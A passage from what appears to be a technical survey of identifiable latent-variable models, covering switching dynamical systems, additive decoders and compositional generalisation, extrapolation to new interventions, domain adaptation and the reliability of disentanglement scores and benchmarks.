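| CtrlNS | Invertible | Observations | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| SDCI | None | Previous regime and variables | Yes | Yes | No | Not applicable |
| Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues | Invertible | Previous regime and factors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some entries need qualification. Hälvä and Hyvärinen's model has no dynamics within a regime, so there are none to recover, but their theorem does identify the factors and the switching probabilities. In the last row, finding the number of regimes requires the switching probabilities to be analytic.

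### Exact likelihood

The usual way to fit a switching dynamical system is with a VAE, as Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li do. For any given sequence of factors, their method sums over the regimes exactly, but an encoder has to approximate the distribution of the factors given the film. The VAE's lower bound is below the log likelihood by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. If the encoder cannot represent the posterior, parameters that fit the data less well may have the highest bound because their posterior is easier to approximate. Training can then result in the wrong factors even though the model is identifiable.

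ΩSDS, the estimator from the paper on recurrent switching, avoids this gap by using a normalising flow as its mixing function. A flow is a neural network whose layers are all invertible and whose effect on volume is easy to compute. Running it backwards turns each frame into exactly one set of factors and noise values, so there is no posterior over the factors to approximate. The log likelihood of a film is

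log p(x₁, …, x_T) = Σₜ log |det J_f⁻¹(xₜ)| + log p(z₁, …, z_T) + log p(ε₁, …, ε_T),

where J_f⁻¹ is the Jacobian of the inverse flow.

The middle term is a sum over all sequences of regimes. With four regimes and 64 frames, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them. The forward algorithm, a standard method for hidden Markov models, makes the sum manageable. Let αₜ(k) be the joint density of the factors up to time t and regime k at time t. Then

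αₜ(k) = p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, sₜ = k) Σⱼ Qⱼₖ(zₜ₋₁) αₜ₋₁(j).

Each new frame adds only 16 terms, or about 1,000 for the whole film. Adding up the final values α_T(k) gives the exact density.

Training can fail even when the objective is exact, because switching models often collapse and leave some regimes unused. To reduce this risk, Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues generally initialise the dynamics model from principal components of the data and keep the flow's factors close to those components early in training.

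There is also no full proof of consistency yet, which would show that the estimates approach the truth, up to the allowed ambiguity, as the data grow. Pouzo, Psaradakis and Sola proved a consistency result in 2022 for regime-switching models whose switching probabilities depend on observed variables. In ΩSDS, these probabilities depend instead on the factors, which are outputs of the flow and change whenever training changes it. A proof would have to cover the flow, the dynamics and the switching probabilities together. It would probably also assume that the model is correct and that training finds the global maximum of the likelihood, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

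## Theorems that link identifiability to generalisation beyond the training data

The theorems so far describe what the training distribution determines. Even if one of them applies perfectly and a model's codes equal the true factors for every training picture, the model can still fail on a new kind of picture. Its decoder may render an unseen combination of factors wrongly, and its encoder may return the wrong code for the new picture. A predictor that uses the codes may also fail on codes unlike those in its training data.

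For example, a red ball and a blue ball slide up and down two parallel rods, at heights between 1 and 4. The training pictures never show both balls above 2.5.

| | Blue at 1 | Blue at 2 | Blue at 3 | Blue at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Red at 4** | in training | in training | never | never |
| **Red at 3** | in training | in training | never | never |
| **Red at 2** | in training | in training | in training | in training |
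| **Red at 1** | in training | in training | in training | in training |

A second decoder could render the same pictures but add a green patch whenever both balls are above 2.5. Both decoders fit the training pictures perfectly with the same correct codes, but they produce different pictures for all four missing combinations.

Assumptions about the distribution of the factors cannot solve this problem. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen et al., 2024) considers an extreme case with two balls, in which each height of either ball occurs with only one height of the other. The training factors then lie on a curve, while the possible combinations fill a square. Only a restriction on the mixing function can connect its values on the curve to its values elsewhere in the square.

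### Additive decoders

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, assume that a picture is a sum of simpler pictures:

f(z) = Σ_B f⁽ᴮ⁾(z_B).

Each block B contains the factors of one object. For the two balls, f(z₁, z₂) = r(z₁) + b(z₂), where r draws the red ball on a black background and b draws the blue one. The green patch violates this assumption because it depends on both heights.

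If f is additive, we can calculate the missing pictures pixel by pixel. For example,

f(4, 4) = f(4, 1) + f(1, 4) − f(1, 1).

Adding the first two pictures gives both balls at the top and both at the bottom, and subtracting the third removes the ones at the bottom. The seven combinations in the bottom row and left column of the table are enough to calculate all 16.

This calculation uses the true heights, which an autoencoder has to find for itself. Suppose its decoder is also additive and it reconstructs every training picture. Let v be the map from its codes c to the true heights. Then

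r(v₁(c)) + b(v₂(c)) = r̂(c₁) + b̂(c₂).

Differentiating once by c₁ and once by c₂ makes the right side zero, which leaves

r″ ∂₁v₁ ∂₂v₁ + r′ ∂₁∂₂v₁ + b″ ∂₁v₂ ∂₂v₂ + b′ ∂₁∂₂v₂ = 0.

Here r′, r″, b′ and b″ are vectors with one entry per pixel. If they are linearly independent, their coefficients must all be zero. In particular, ∂₁v₁ ∂₂v₁ = 0, so near any point the red ball's height depends on only one code coordinate, and the same holds for the blue ball. The proof adapts the argument of Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner for shuffled pairs, replacing the additive log density with an additive picture.

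Lachapelle and colleagues call the linear independence condition sufficient nonlinearity. For two balls that each move in two dimensions, it requires ten linearly independent vectors, four of first derivatives and six of second derivatives. A linear mixing function fails the condition because its second derivatives are zero, and the true factors then cannot be distinguished from a rotation of them.

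The heights do not have to be independent, and their support can have almost any shape, including the L shape in the table. The full result has three further conditions:

- The support must have no isolated points or thin strands. Factors with a density satisfy this, but heights restricted to exactly four levels would not, so the cells in the table stand for small ranges of heights.
- It must be possible to move between any two settings in the support without leaving it.
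- Each object's own decoder must give different pictures for different factor values.

The support must be connected. If the training pictures show only both balls low or both balls high, for example, one code coordinate could record the red ball's height in the low pictures and the blue ball's height in the high ones. Even with correct codes, the decoder could add a grey background when the red ball is high and subtract the same grey when the blue ball is high. The grey cancels in every training picture but appears when only the red ball is high.

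Under these conditions, the autoencoder recovers each object's factors as a block. Its decoder is also correct on the *Cartesian-product extension* of the support, which contains every combination of values that the objects take separately in training. In this example, the extension is the whole table. The theorem does not cover a ball at height 5, which never occurs in training.

Some combinations in the extension may also be impossible. If both balls were on the same rod, they could never be at the same height, but an additive decoder would render them in the same place and add their colours. It also cannot render one object hiding another.

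### Encoding the new pictures

The theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues concerns the decoder. In training, the encoder receives no picture with both balls high, so its output for such a picture is arbitrary. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, solve this by making the autoencoder produce its own training examples:

1. Encode two training pictures, such as those with heights (4, 1) and (1, 4).
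2. Combine the red ball's code from the first picture with the blue ball's code from the second.
3. Decode the result. Since the decoder is additive, this gives a correct picture of both balls at the top.
4. Encode the new picture, and penalise any difference from the code in step 2.

If g is the encoder, f̂ the decoder and z′ a recombined code, the penalty is the *compositional consistency loss*

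E ‖g(f̂(z′)) − z′‖².

When this loss and the reconstruction error are both zero, the encoder recovers every object's factors for all combinations. The result is block identifiability with one block, or "slot", per object.

Their theorem also requires every pixel to respond to at most one object at a time, and the pixels of one object to share information. The support must be convex, which excludes the L shape, and must contain every value of each object's factors. A diagonal band in which the balls are at most one level apart would qualify, though it covers only ten of the 16 combinations.

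Many object-centric models are not additive, because they normalise masks across objects to decide which object each pixel belongs to. Experiments with one such model, Slot Attention, support using both an additive decoder and the extra loss. In more complicated scenes, recombining codes at random could create implausible training pictures, such as one with two backgrounds.

### Objects that overlap or interact

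Objects in real pictures hide each other, cast shadows and produce reflections. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow such effects if we already know the rule for combining the objects. They write

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂)),

where φ₁ and φ₂ draw the objects and C might paste the first drawing over the second. The training data include the true factor values, so recovering the factors is not part of the problem. A model with the same C then renders new combinations correctly if the training data reveal each object fully and the model's separate drawings are correct for at least one training picture.

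The meaning of "fully" depends on C. When one object can hide another, every pixel of the hidden object must be visible in some training picture. If the two balls shared a rod and always stayed close together, the front ball might permanently cover part of the back one. The diagonal band would then be too narrow, even though it is wide enough for an additive decoder.

Brady and colleagues do not assume a known rule. They classify interactions between objects by their complexity:

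- With no interaction, no pixel responds to both objects at the same setting.
- With first-order interaction, a pixel may respond to both, but the effect of moving one object does not depend on the other. This is the additive case.
- With second-order interaction, the effect of moving one object may depend on the other, but every third derivative that involves both objects is zero.

For two balls with one factor each, the last case means that

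f(z₁, z₂) = r(z₁) + b(z₂) + k z₁z₂,

where k has one value per pixel and might describe a faint reflection. Four training pictures determine it, since k = f(2, 2) − f(2, 1) − f(1, 2) + f(1, 1). The picture with both balls at the top is then

f(4, 4) = f(4, 1) + f(1, 4) − f(1, 1) + 9k.

If k is 0.02 for some pixel, an additive decoder would underestimate its brightness by 0.18. The more flexible model also needs more training data, because the bottom row and left column do not determine k.

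The theorem assumes what Brady and colleagues call interaction asymmetry, the principle that parts of the same object interact in a more complex way than parts of different objects. If interactions between different objects are of order n at most, the principle requires that no object's factors can be split into two groups whose interactions are also of order n at most. They prove both object-wise recovery and generalisation to new combinations for n up to 2, and conjecture that both hold for larger n.

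### Interventions and perturbations outside the training range

In the examples above, each object's factor values appeared in the training data and only the combinations were new. In *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023) instead predict the outcome of an action stronger than any in the training data.

Suppose a grower sets a greenhouse heater to A, which affects the temperature Z inside the leaves. The data include the setting, a picture X of the leaves and their growth Y, but not Z:

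Z = MA + V, X = g(Z), Y = ℓ(Z) + U.

The noise terms V and U may depend on each other, because sunshine both warms leaves and speeds up growth, but the heater setting is independent of both. The grower has tried settings between −1 and 1, where 0 is the usual setting, and wants to know the average growth at a setting of 3.

Plotting growth against the setting does not answer this. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that two models of this form can agree on the average growth at every setting in the training data and disagree elsewhere. If we know Z, however, we can use a method from econometrics called control functions:

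1. Regress Z on A to find M, and compute the remainder V = Z − MA.
2. Regress Y on both Z and V. The average of Y is ℓ(Z) + λ(V), where λ(V) accounts for common causes such as sunshine.
3. Average ℓ(3M + V) over the values of V in the data.

If M = 1, V is standard normal and ℓ(z) = 10 − z², the prediction is 10 − (9 + 1) = 0. Average growth was between 8 and 9 at the settings in the training data.

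This works because V can take any value, so the leaves have occasionally been as warm as they would be at setting 3. Such observations may be rare. If the grower tried all settings between −1 and 1 equally often, only about 0.4% of the observations have a leaf temperature above 3, whereas half would at setting 3.

Since Z is hidden, the grower first trains an autoencoder on the pictures, with the constraint that the average code must be a linear function of A. Saengkyongam and colleagues prove that this recovers Z up to an affine map. For this result, there must be at least as many action variables as factors, and the actions must affect the factors linearly. The affine map doesn't make predictions worse because the regression on the codes can compensate for it, just as the grower could predict growth equally well from temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

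Sometimes a researcher needs to predict the whole distribution of observations, such as how cells would look after treatment with two drugs tested only separately. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each perturbation shifts the hidden factors by a fixed amount and that these shifts add up. If drug 1 shifts two factors by (2, 1) and drug 2 shifts them by (−1, 3), both drugs together shift them by (1, 4).

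The theorem shows that the factors can be recovered up to a rotation or reflection, which is sufficient because the shifts still add after either transformation. The accompanying method, a *perturbation distribution autoencoder*, encodes cells from one condition, replaces their shift with that of a second condition and decodes the result. It is trained to make these simulated cells resemble real cells from that second condition. The prediction for two drugs together will be wrong if one drug changes the other's effect on the hidden factors.

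### One condition for recovery and extrapolation

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, show that recovery and extrapolation depend on the same equation. In their models, an attribute a, such as a room, a dose or an intervention, changes the distribution of the factors but not the mixing function. The *attribute potential* compares the factors' density under a with their density under a reference attribute a₀:

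Δₐ(z) = log p(z | a) − log p(z | a₀).

Several earlier proofs used such log ratios. In the example of the photographer's rooms, the potential of room 1 was z₁ − ½.

Suppose two models produce the same distribution of pictures for every attribute in the training data. Let τ be the map from the second model's factors to the first's, and let Δ′ be the second model's potential. Yi and colleagues prove that, for all these attributes,

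Δ′ₐ(z) = Δₐ(τ(z)).

An identifiability proof shows that only harmless maps τ, such as reordering and rescaling, satisfy this equation for the training attributes. The two models agree about a new attribute exactly when the equation also holds for that attribute.

The equation does not extend to new attributes unless the researcher assumes how they relate to the old ones. If the car's average position and colour can be anything in each room, pictures from five rooms might be enough to identify both factors perfectly and still give no information about the averages in a sixth.

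Yi and colleagues give one sufficient condition. Apart from normalising constants, the potentials must be linear in some known features of the attribute, and the new attribute's features must be a weighted sum of the training attributes' features, with weights that add up to 1. Weights can be negative, so doses 0 and 1 are enough to predict dose 3, because 3 = −2 × 0 + 3 × 1. The theorem on additive shifts is a special case for normally distributed factors.

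The features can also describe combinations. Suppose ten drugs may interact in pairs, but larger groups have no further effect on the log density. The 56 experiments with no drug, each drug alone and each pair then determine the results of all 1,024 combinations. For three drugs, the potential of the full combination is the sum of the potentials for the three pairs minus the sum of those for the three single drugs, apart from a constant.

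Interventions on different factors are simpler because their potentials add. In the earlier example of the fan and the heat-sensitive paint, reducing the variance of the car's position to ¼ had the potential log 2 − 1.5z₁², and repainting the cars had the potential ½z₁² − z₁z₂. Doing both gives log 2 − z₁² − z₁z₂, so data from the baseline and the two separate interventions determine the pictures that both together would produce.

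The theory requires the factors to have the same support under every attribute. It therefore excludes *do* interventions.

### Generalisation without full identification

The equation can hold for a new attribute even if τ mixes some factors. Suppose position, colour and brightness are independent standard normal variables, and a fan at setting a raises the average position by a. The training pictures come from settings 0 and 1. We could rotate colour and brightness by an angle that depends on position without changing the distribution at either setting, so the data do not identify these two factors. They nevertheless determine the distribution of pictures at setting 3:

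p(x | 3) = e⁻³ p(x | 1)³ / p(x | 0)².

This formula contains no hidden factors and relies only on the assumptions about the fan and the normal distribution. In practice, it may need very accurate estimates, because pictures typical of setting 3 are rare in the training data and a 10% error in p(x | 1) becomes a 33% error in the prediction.

Domain adaptation is a more common task in which partial recovery may be enough. A researcher has labelled pictures from several source domains, such as photographs and cartoons, and wants to classify unlabelled pictures from a target domain. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) separates factors whose distribution changes between domains from those whose distribution does not. It shows how to use this partial recovery and the source labels to build a classifier for the target domain.

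*Latent Covariate Shift* (2022) requires recovering only the content that causes the label, and only up to scale, because the classifier can compensate for the scale. The style factors can remain unidentified. However, its proposition assumes that nonlinear ICA has already recovered all the underlying noise terms, so the result still depends on strong assumptions despite the weaker goal.

Partial recovery can also be too coarse. In *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Ng, Li and colleagues (2025) study the label's *Markov blanket*, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. In their example, the label indicates whether a picture shows a horse. The shape of the head is a cause of the label, a saddle is an effect, and the background may be another cause of the saddle.

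The Markov blanket contains all the information in the factors that helps predict the label. But recovering it as a single block may not be enough for a new domain. Suppose saddles are four times as common in pictures with horses as in pictures without them. If half the source pictures show horses, a picture with a saddle has an 80% chance of showing one. If only a tenth of the target pictures show horses, the correct probability is 31%, but the source classifier still gives 80%. To correct it, we need to know that the saddle is an effect of the label, which means its frequency among horses stays the same when horses become rarer. A code that mixes causes with effects does not tell us which factors are effects.

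Ng, Li and colleagues therefore recover causes, effects and other causes of the effects as three separate blocks. The prediction for the target domain then follows from

P(label | x) ∝ P(effects | label, other causes) × P(label | causes).

An invertible transformation within each block does not affect the result. Both terms may differ in the target domain. Unlabelled target images can determine them if there are enough source domains and the distribution of the effects changes in only a few ways.

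The method was more accurate on average than earlier ones on two image benchmarks, but its theorem cannot explain this success. The theorem requires at least five source domains to recover even two factors, and each benchmark has three.

Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, consider a model that must work in a new domain without any data from it during training. A hidden category, such as socio-economic group, affects both the input and the label, and its frequencies change. One noisy indicator of the category, such as family income, or data from several sources can identify each person's category probabilities approximately. The error is at most a constant times

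(1 − η)/(2η − 1),

where, for every category, some input makes that category at least η likely. This expression is 0.125 for η = 0.9 and 0.01 for η = 0.99. When the model is in use, it estimates the new frequencies and reweights its predictions. The new domain cannot contain a category that was absent from the training data, so this method adjusts to new proportions but does not extrapolate.

### Training data and the choice between continuations

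All these results depend on assumptions about how a function continues beyond the training data, so it would be useful to test those assumptions on the training distribution. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such tests. It uses "identifiability" to mean determining how a function continues, and makes no claim about recovering latent factors.

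Their main example compares sin x with its Taylor polynomial of degree 9. Between −π and π, the two functions differ by at most 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Suppose we have n noisy measurements from the training range. Let ε be the root mean square difference between the two functions there and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Whatever test we use, for at least one of the two functions it will choose correctly with a probability of no more than

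Φ(√n ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This applies to every criterion that uses only these data, including cross-validation. In the example, ε is about 0.0015. With σ = 0.1, the limit is 53% for 100 measurements and 77% for 10,000. It is close to 100% for a million, so the theorem does not rule out telling the functions apart with enough data.

Even when the data contain enough information, a neural network may not use it. Aguilar and colleagues trained networks on noise-free values of sin x between −π and π. A network with x as its input had an error of 0.3% in this range and 156% between π and 3π. An identical network with sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of 0.3% in both ranges, because these inputs repeat every 2π and so take the same values beyond π as in the training range.

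A model can fail to extrapolate even with good inputs. Another experiment fitted models to y = x² for x between 1 and 2, then tested them for x between 2 and 10. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of x and y had an error of 3%. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, had an error of 85% with the same logarithms, because its predictions stayed within the range of the training values.

A few measurements just outside the training range can be more informative than thousands inside it. The sine and the polynomial differ by 0.56 at 1.5π, so a single measurement there with the same noise would identify the right function more than 99% of the time. One picture with both balls at height 3 would show whether the green patch exists.

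## Tests of whether methods recover the factors

The theorems describe what a method would recover with unlimited data and perfect training, so researchers use experiments to test how close a real training run comes to that result. Usually, a researcher draws factor values from a known distribution and passes them through a known mixing function, such as a rendering program or a neural network with random weights. The researcher then trains a method on the outputs and compares its codes with the true factors, using a score such as the MCC.

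A high score shows that the estimator works on data of this kind, despite finite samples and imperfect optimisation. It is not evidence that real data satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because researchers usually build the test data to satisfy them. For example, when Balsells-Rodas and colleagues tested ΩSDS, their estimator for switching dynamical systems, they redrew the noise variances whenever the ratios between regimes were too similar. They also calculated how clearly the regimes differed. The smallest margin in any data set was 3.8, and the theorem required only 0.2. These precautions are sensible when testing an estimator, but researchers cannot take them with real data.

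A low score may mean that training failed or that the data violated an assumption, and finding out which often takes further experiments.

### Thousands of models without labels

Besides proving their impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues tested six methods that were popular at the time. All six were VAEs with a modified loss intended to make the codes independent. One of them, the β-VAE, multiplies the usual penalty for departing from the prior by a constant β. They trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on seven data sets, about 12,600 models in all. The data sets contained pictures with known factors, such as simple shapes, some on noisy backgrounds or patches of Munch's painting *The Scream*.

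The random seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, so a method that looked better than its rivals after a few training runs might just have been lucky. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without using the true factors, which a user with unlabelled pictures would not have. Reusing penalty strengths that had worked well on one data set did not solve this problem on another.

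The penalties didn't quite have the intended effect either. Training uses random samples from the distribution that the encoder returns for each picture, but researchers usually take the mean of that distribution as the picture's code. Stronger penalties generally made the samples less correlated across pictures, but made the means more correlated in all but one of the methods shown. Sampling adds independent noise to the means, which reduces correlation, so the samples can be nearly uncorrelated even when the means are not.

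The study used six disentanglement scores. Most of them ranked the models in broadly similar ways, though on some data sets the agreement was only mild. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports that the scores differ systematically and do not always agree on which models are disentangled.

### A plain autoencoder with ICA

Nelson and colleagues tested the much simpler method that their theorem suggests, an ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA. They measured three properties, each on a scale where higher is better:

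- **Modularity** (InfoM) is the degree to which each code depends on only one factor.
- **Explicitness** (InfoE) is the degree to which the codes capture all the information about the factors.
- **Compactness** (InfoC) is the degree to which each factor affects only one code.

A representation can be modular without being compact. Suppose a model represents hue as a point on a colour wheel, with one code for each coordinate. Both codes depend only on hue, so they are perfectly modular, but they are not compact because hue affects two codes. Nelson and colleagues regard compactness as the least important of the three.

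The table gives averages over four data sets. The β-TCVAE is another of the methods in the study by Locatello and colleagues.

| Method | Modularity | Explicitness | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 |

ICA clearly improved the autoencoder's codes, but the evidence that it beats the β-VAE is weaker. Nelson and colleagues copied the β-VAE's scores from an earlier paper instead of training it themselves. ICA's lead in modularity also comes almost entirely from one data set, Shapes3D, where ICA scored 0.79 and the β-VAE 0.59. Without Shapes3D, their averages would be 0.60 and 0.59. On MPI3D, the only one of the four data sets with real photographs, the β-VAE was slightly ahead in modularity and further ahead in explicitness.

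The researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings, as the earlier paper had done for its methods. The scores therefore show what each method can achieve when labels are available, and choosing a model without labels remains a problem. The autoencoder does have the advantage that Nelson and colleagues varied only one setting, the strength of weight decay, which penalises large weights.

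### Problems with the scores

Joshi and colleagues surveyed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA from 2020 to 2025. The MCC was the main score in 25 of them and R² in nine. To test the scores, they constructed codes with an exactly known relation to the factors, so that training could not affect the results.

Besides the MCC's weakness with correlated factors, they found that it ignores missing ones. It averages only over matched pairs, so a code that keeps only one factor out of ten scores a perfect 1. R² falls because a regression cannot predict the missing factors. However, none of the scores accounted for factors that are redundant because two others determine them. In the earlier circuit example, R² penalises a code that omits the voltage even if it includes the current and the resistance.

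Extra codes can also make scores too low or too high. The MCC is too low when several codes jointly represent each factor, as with the colour wheel, because it matches each factor with only one code. It fell from about 0.85 with two codes per factor to 0.65 with ten, although the factors were fully recoverable in both cases. A score called DCI disentanglement, which measures whether each code helps to predict only one factor, was too high for codes that were linear mixtures of all the factors. It rose from 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of codes increased.

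With many codes and few samples, some codes will match the factors by chance. Joshi and colleagues estimate that random codes have an expected MCC of roughly

√(2 log m / n),

where m is the number of codes and n the number of samples. For 4,096 codes, the width of a layer in some language models, this gives 0.24 with 300 samples and 0.58 with 50. The problem is relevant to *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of realistic simulated images and videos. Since the number of factors is usually unknown in practice, one of its scores lets a method have more codes than there are factors and counts only the best matches.

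Joshi and colleagues advise against relying on the MCC when there are more than a tenth as many codes as samples. This seems too strict for large samples, since their formula gives a score of only about 0.04 for 1,000 random codes and 10,000 samples. They also suggest reporting the score of random codes of the same size, which works regardless of the ratio and takes almost no effort.

R² can also mislead when one factor affects another. In the earlier example of heat-sensitive paint, colour equals position plus independent noise with the same variance as position. A code that contains only position explains half the variance of colour, even though it has no separate information about colour. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show how misleading this can be in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*. They trained a model to recover the first of three causally related factors, then spoiled its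 code by mixing in the other two.

| Code | R² for factor 1 | R² for factor 2 | R² for factor 3 | T-MEX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 only | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Factor 1 mixed with factors 2 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

A reader who wants a code with a high R² for one factor and low values for the others might well prefer the spoiled code. Yao and colleagues' T-MEX score avoids this mistake. For each code and factor, it tests whether the code still depends on the factor when the other factors are fixed. The score counts the tests that contradict the pattern the theory predicts. A code for position passes the test for colour because it does not vary among pictures of cars in the same place.

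T-MEX still requires the true factors, and its results depend on the quality of the statistical tests. Joshi and colleagues found that it also has trouble with redundant factors and extra codes.

### Switching dynamical systems

Balsells-Rodas and colleagues generated sequences with 3 to 20 factors and passed them through random neural networks. When there were as many observed variables as factors, the MCC of the ΩSDS estimator stayed high as the number of factors grew, while that of the VAE-based methods declined.

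On data with ten factors and four regimes, ΩSDS recovered the factors much better than four VAEs that made the same assumptions about how the data arose but had different encoders or objectives. Its MCC was 0.98, compared with 0.62 or 0.63 for the VAEs. Since the assumptions about the data were the same, this difference must come from estimation. Three of the VAEs still identified the regimes about as well as ΩSDS, with F1 scores of at least 0.99 (F1 combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match). The VAEs did better with three or five factors, or with five times as many observed variables as factors, so their low MCC here is not a general failure of VAEs.

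In another test, the probability of switching depended on the factors. ΩSDS had an MCC of 0.95, and iSDS, an earlier VAE-based method with an identifiability theorem, had 0.72. This comparison is less informative about estimation because the data violated iSDS's assumption that switching probabilities are fixed.

The researchers also generated 10,000 short videos of a ball bouncing inside a square box. Each method received 64 frames of a new video, inferred the ball's direction in each frame, and predicted its direction in the next 36. In a separate test, the methods received five frames and generated the next 500. The last column of the table gives the perceptual difference between the generated and true frames, where lower is better.

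| Method | Switching can depend on the ball's position | F1, observed frames | F1, predicted frames | Difference after 500 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ΩSDS | Yes | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.027 |
| SNLDS | Yes | 0.998 | 0.913 | 0.059 |
| ΩSDS, restricted version | No | 0.867 | 0.362 | 0.092 |
| iSDS | No | 0.819 | 0.345 | 0.106 |
| VRNN | Has no regimes | – | – | 0.028 |

SNLDS, a VAE-based method from 2020 that was not designed for identifiability, came a close second in predicting the ball's direction. The restricted version of ΩSDS did almost as badly as iSDS, although both have identifiability theorems. Performance depended most on whether a method could learn that the ball turns at the walls. VRNN, a recurrent network without regimes, generated long videos about as well as ΩSDS.

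We would expect these results from the theory, since forecasting under unchanged conditions does not require identifiability. They also do not show that SNLDS failed to identify anything. Its hidden dynamics are generally similar to those in the theorem for ΩSDS, so it may be nearly identifiable even though its designers did not aim for this. Comparing the codes with the ball's true position would test identification more directly, but the published scores for the videos cover only directions and image quality.

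The lead of ΩSDS over SNLDS is also less certain than it looks. The 95% intervals for predicted directions (0.932 ± 0.004 for ΩSDS and 0.913 ± 0.007 for SNLDS) do not overlap, but they reflect variation between test videos, not between training runs. Locatello and colleagues found that changing the random seed can matter more than changing the method.

### A light tunnel with known controls

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) replaced the simulated mixing function with a physical one. Their light tunnel is a long box with coloured lamps at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotatable polarising filters in between. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue lamps and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the filters. A computer sets all five, so the researchers know the true values behind every picture.

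The filters dim the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) plus a small constant, and reflections from their frames reveal the individual angles. A network trained with labels could recover all five factors from the pictures, so the pictures contained the necessary information. The researchers chose the distribution of the factors and the causal links between them to suit each method. The experiment therefore tests assumptions about the mixing function, not about how factors behave in nature.

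The researchers also trained each of the three methods on output from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel, to find the causes of any failures. If a method succeeds in the simulator but fails in the tunnel, the real mixing function is the likely cause. If it fails in both, something other than noise must be wrong.

**Contrastive learning from interventions**, the method of Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, had an MCC of 0.89 in the simulator and 0.29 in the tunnel with 60,000 pictures. The estimated causal graph differed from the true one by 2 links in the simulator and by an average of 7.6 in the tunnel, where it also changed greatly between training runs. The implementation assumes noiseless mixing, though the theory can be extended to noise that is added to the picture. Noise in the tunnel is more complicated, because the lamps flicker and the filter angles affect the relative strength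 of the noise. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise, possibly because noise makes the effects of interventions harder to detect.

**Learning from several views.** This method is designed to recover the factors that two kinds of measurement share. It recovered the lamp colours from the pictures and a set of light sensors, even though different colours can give similar sensor readings, which violates the theorem's assumption of injectivity. It failed to recover the filter angles from the pictures and the angle sensors. These sensors measure the angles almost directly, and their encoder learned the angles, but the picture encoder did not. An identical picture encoder did learn them when trained with labels, and the method did no better in the simulator. The failure therefore seems to come from training without labels rather than from noise or a lack of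 information.

**CITRIS** uses sequences with recorded intervention targets. Ideally, R² would be 1 between each factor and its own codes, and 0 between different factors. The average R² for matching pairs was 0.09 in the tunnel and 0.12 in the simulator, while the highest value for non-matching pairs was above 0.6 in both. The cause is unclear because CITRIS has many components that interact during training. The original experiments selected models using a score that requires the true factors. Gamella and colleagues omitted this step because a real user would not have those factors, so their result does not show how well CITRIS would perform with it.

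To rule out mistakes of their own, the researchers searched widely over training settings, ran the methods on the original kinds of synthetic data, and consulted the methods' authors. Even so, another architecture or more data might have helped the last two methods. After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, the researchers corrected a statement about R² in the test with several views. Because the factors in that test were correlated, a good code for one factor can also predict others, as in the example of Yao and colleagues.

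Gamella and colleagues argue that "only a negative result is truly informative", since a method that fails in such a simple system will probably fail in more complicated ones, while success in the tunnel would not guarantee success elsewhere. This argument is persuasive for the contrastive method, where the comparison with the simulator points to a specific assumption as the source of the failure. For the other two methods, the results are stronger evidence against the available implementations than against the underlying theory.

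### Applications without known factors

In most applications there are no true factors to compare the results with. Researchers fitted an identifiable switching model with two regimes to monthly records of El Niño and Indian rainfall from 1871 to 2016. One regime covered May to September and the other October to April. In the linear version of the model, El Niño affected rainfall only in summer, which agrees with earlier climate research. A nonlinear version found other links that climate science does not yet support, and the researchers warned that unobserved common causes might explain them. The model worked directly with the two recorded variables, so the study tested whether it could find regimes and causal links rather than recover hidden factors from a mixture.

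Balsells-Rodas and colleagues applied ΩSDS to videos of hip-hop dancers and allowed 16 regimes because the true number is unknown. Some regimes corresponded to recognisable movements, such as moving up or down. The model's predictions looked more like the real videos than iSDS's predictions did, although they did not match the exact dance. In some videos, ΩSDS used only a few of the 16 regimes. The researchers had no true regimes to compare with the inferred ones, and they caution that regimes inferred from human behaviour are not definitive labels unless experts have checked them.

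When outside knowledge is available, as with the seasons, agreement with it is useful evidence that a method has recovered the factors. Accurate prediction is weaker evidence, since VRNN predicted the bouncing ball well without any regimes. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes another test, which is to train the same method from different random starting points and compute the MCC between the resulting codes. A high score is evidence of statistical identifiability, but not of structural identifiability.

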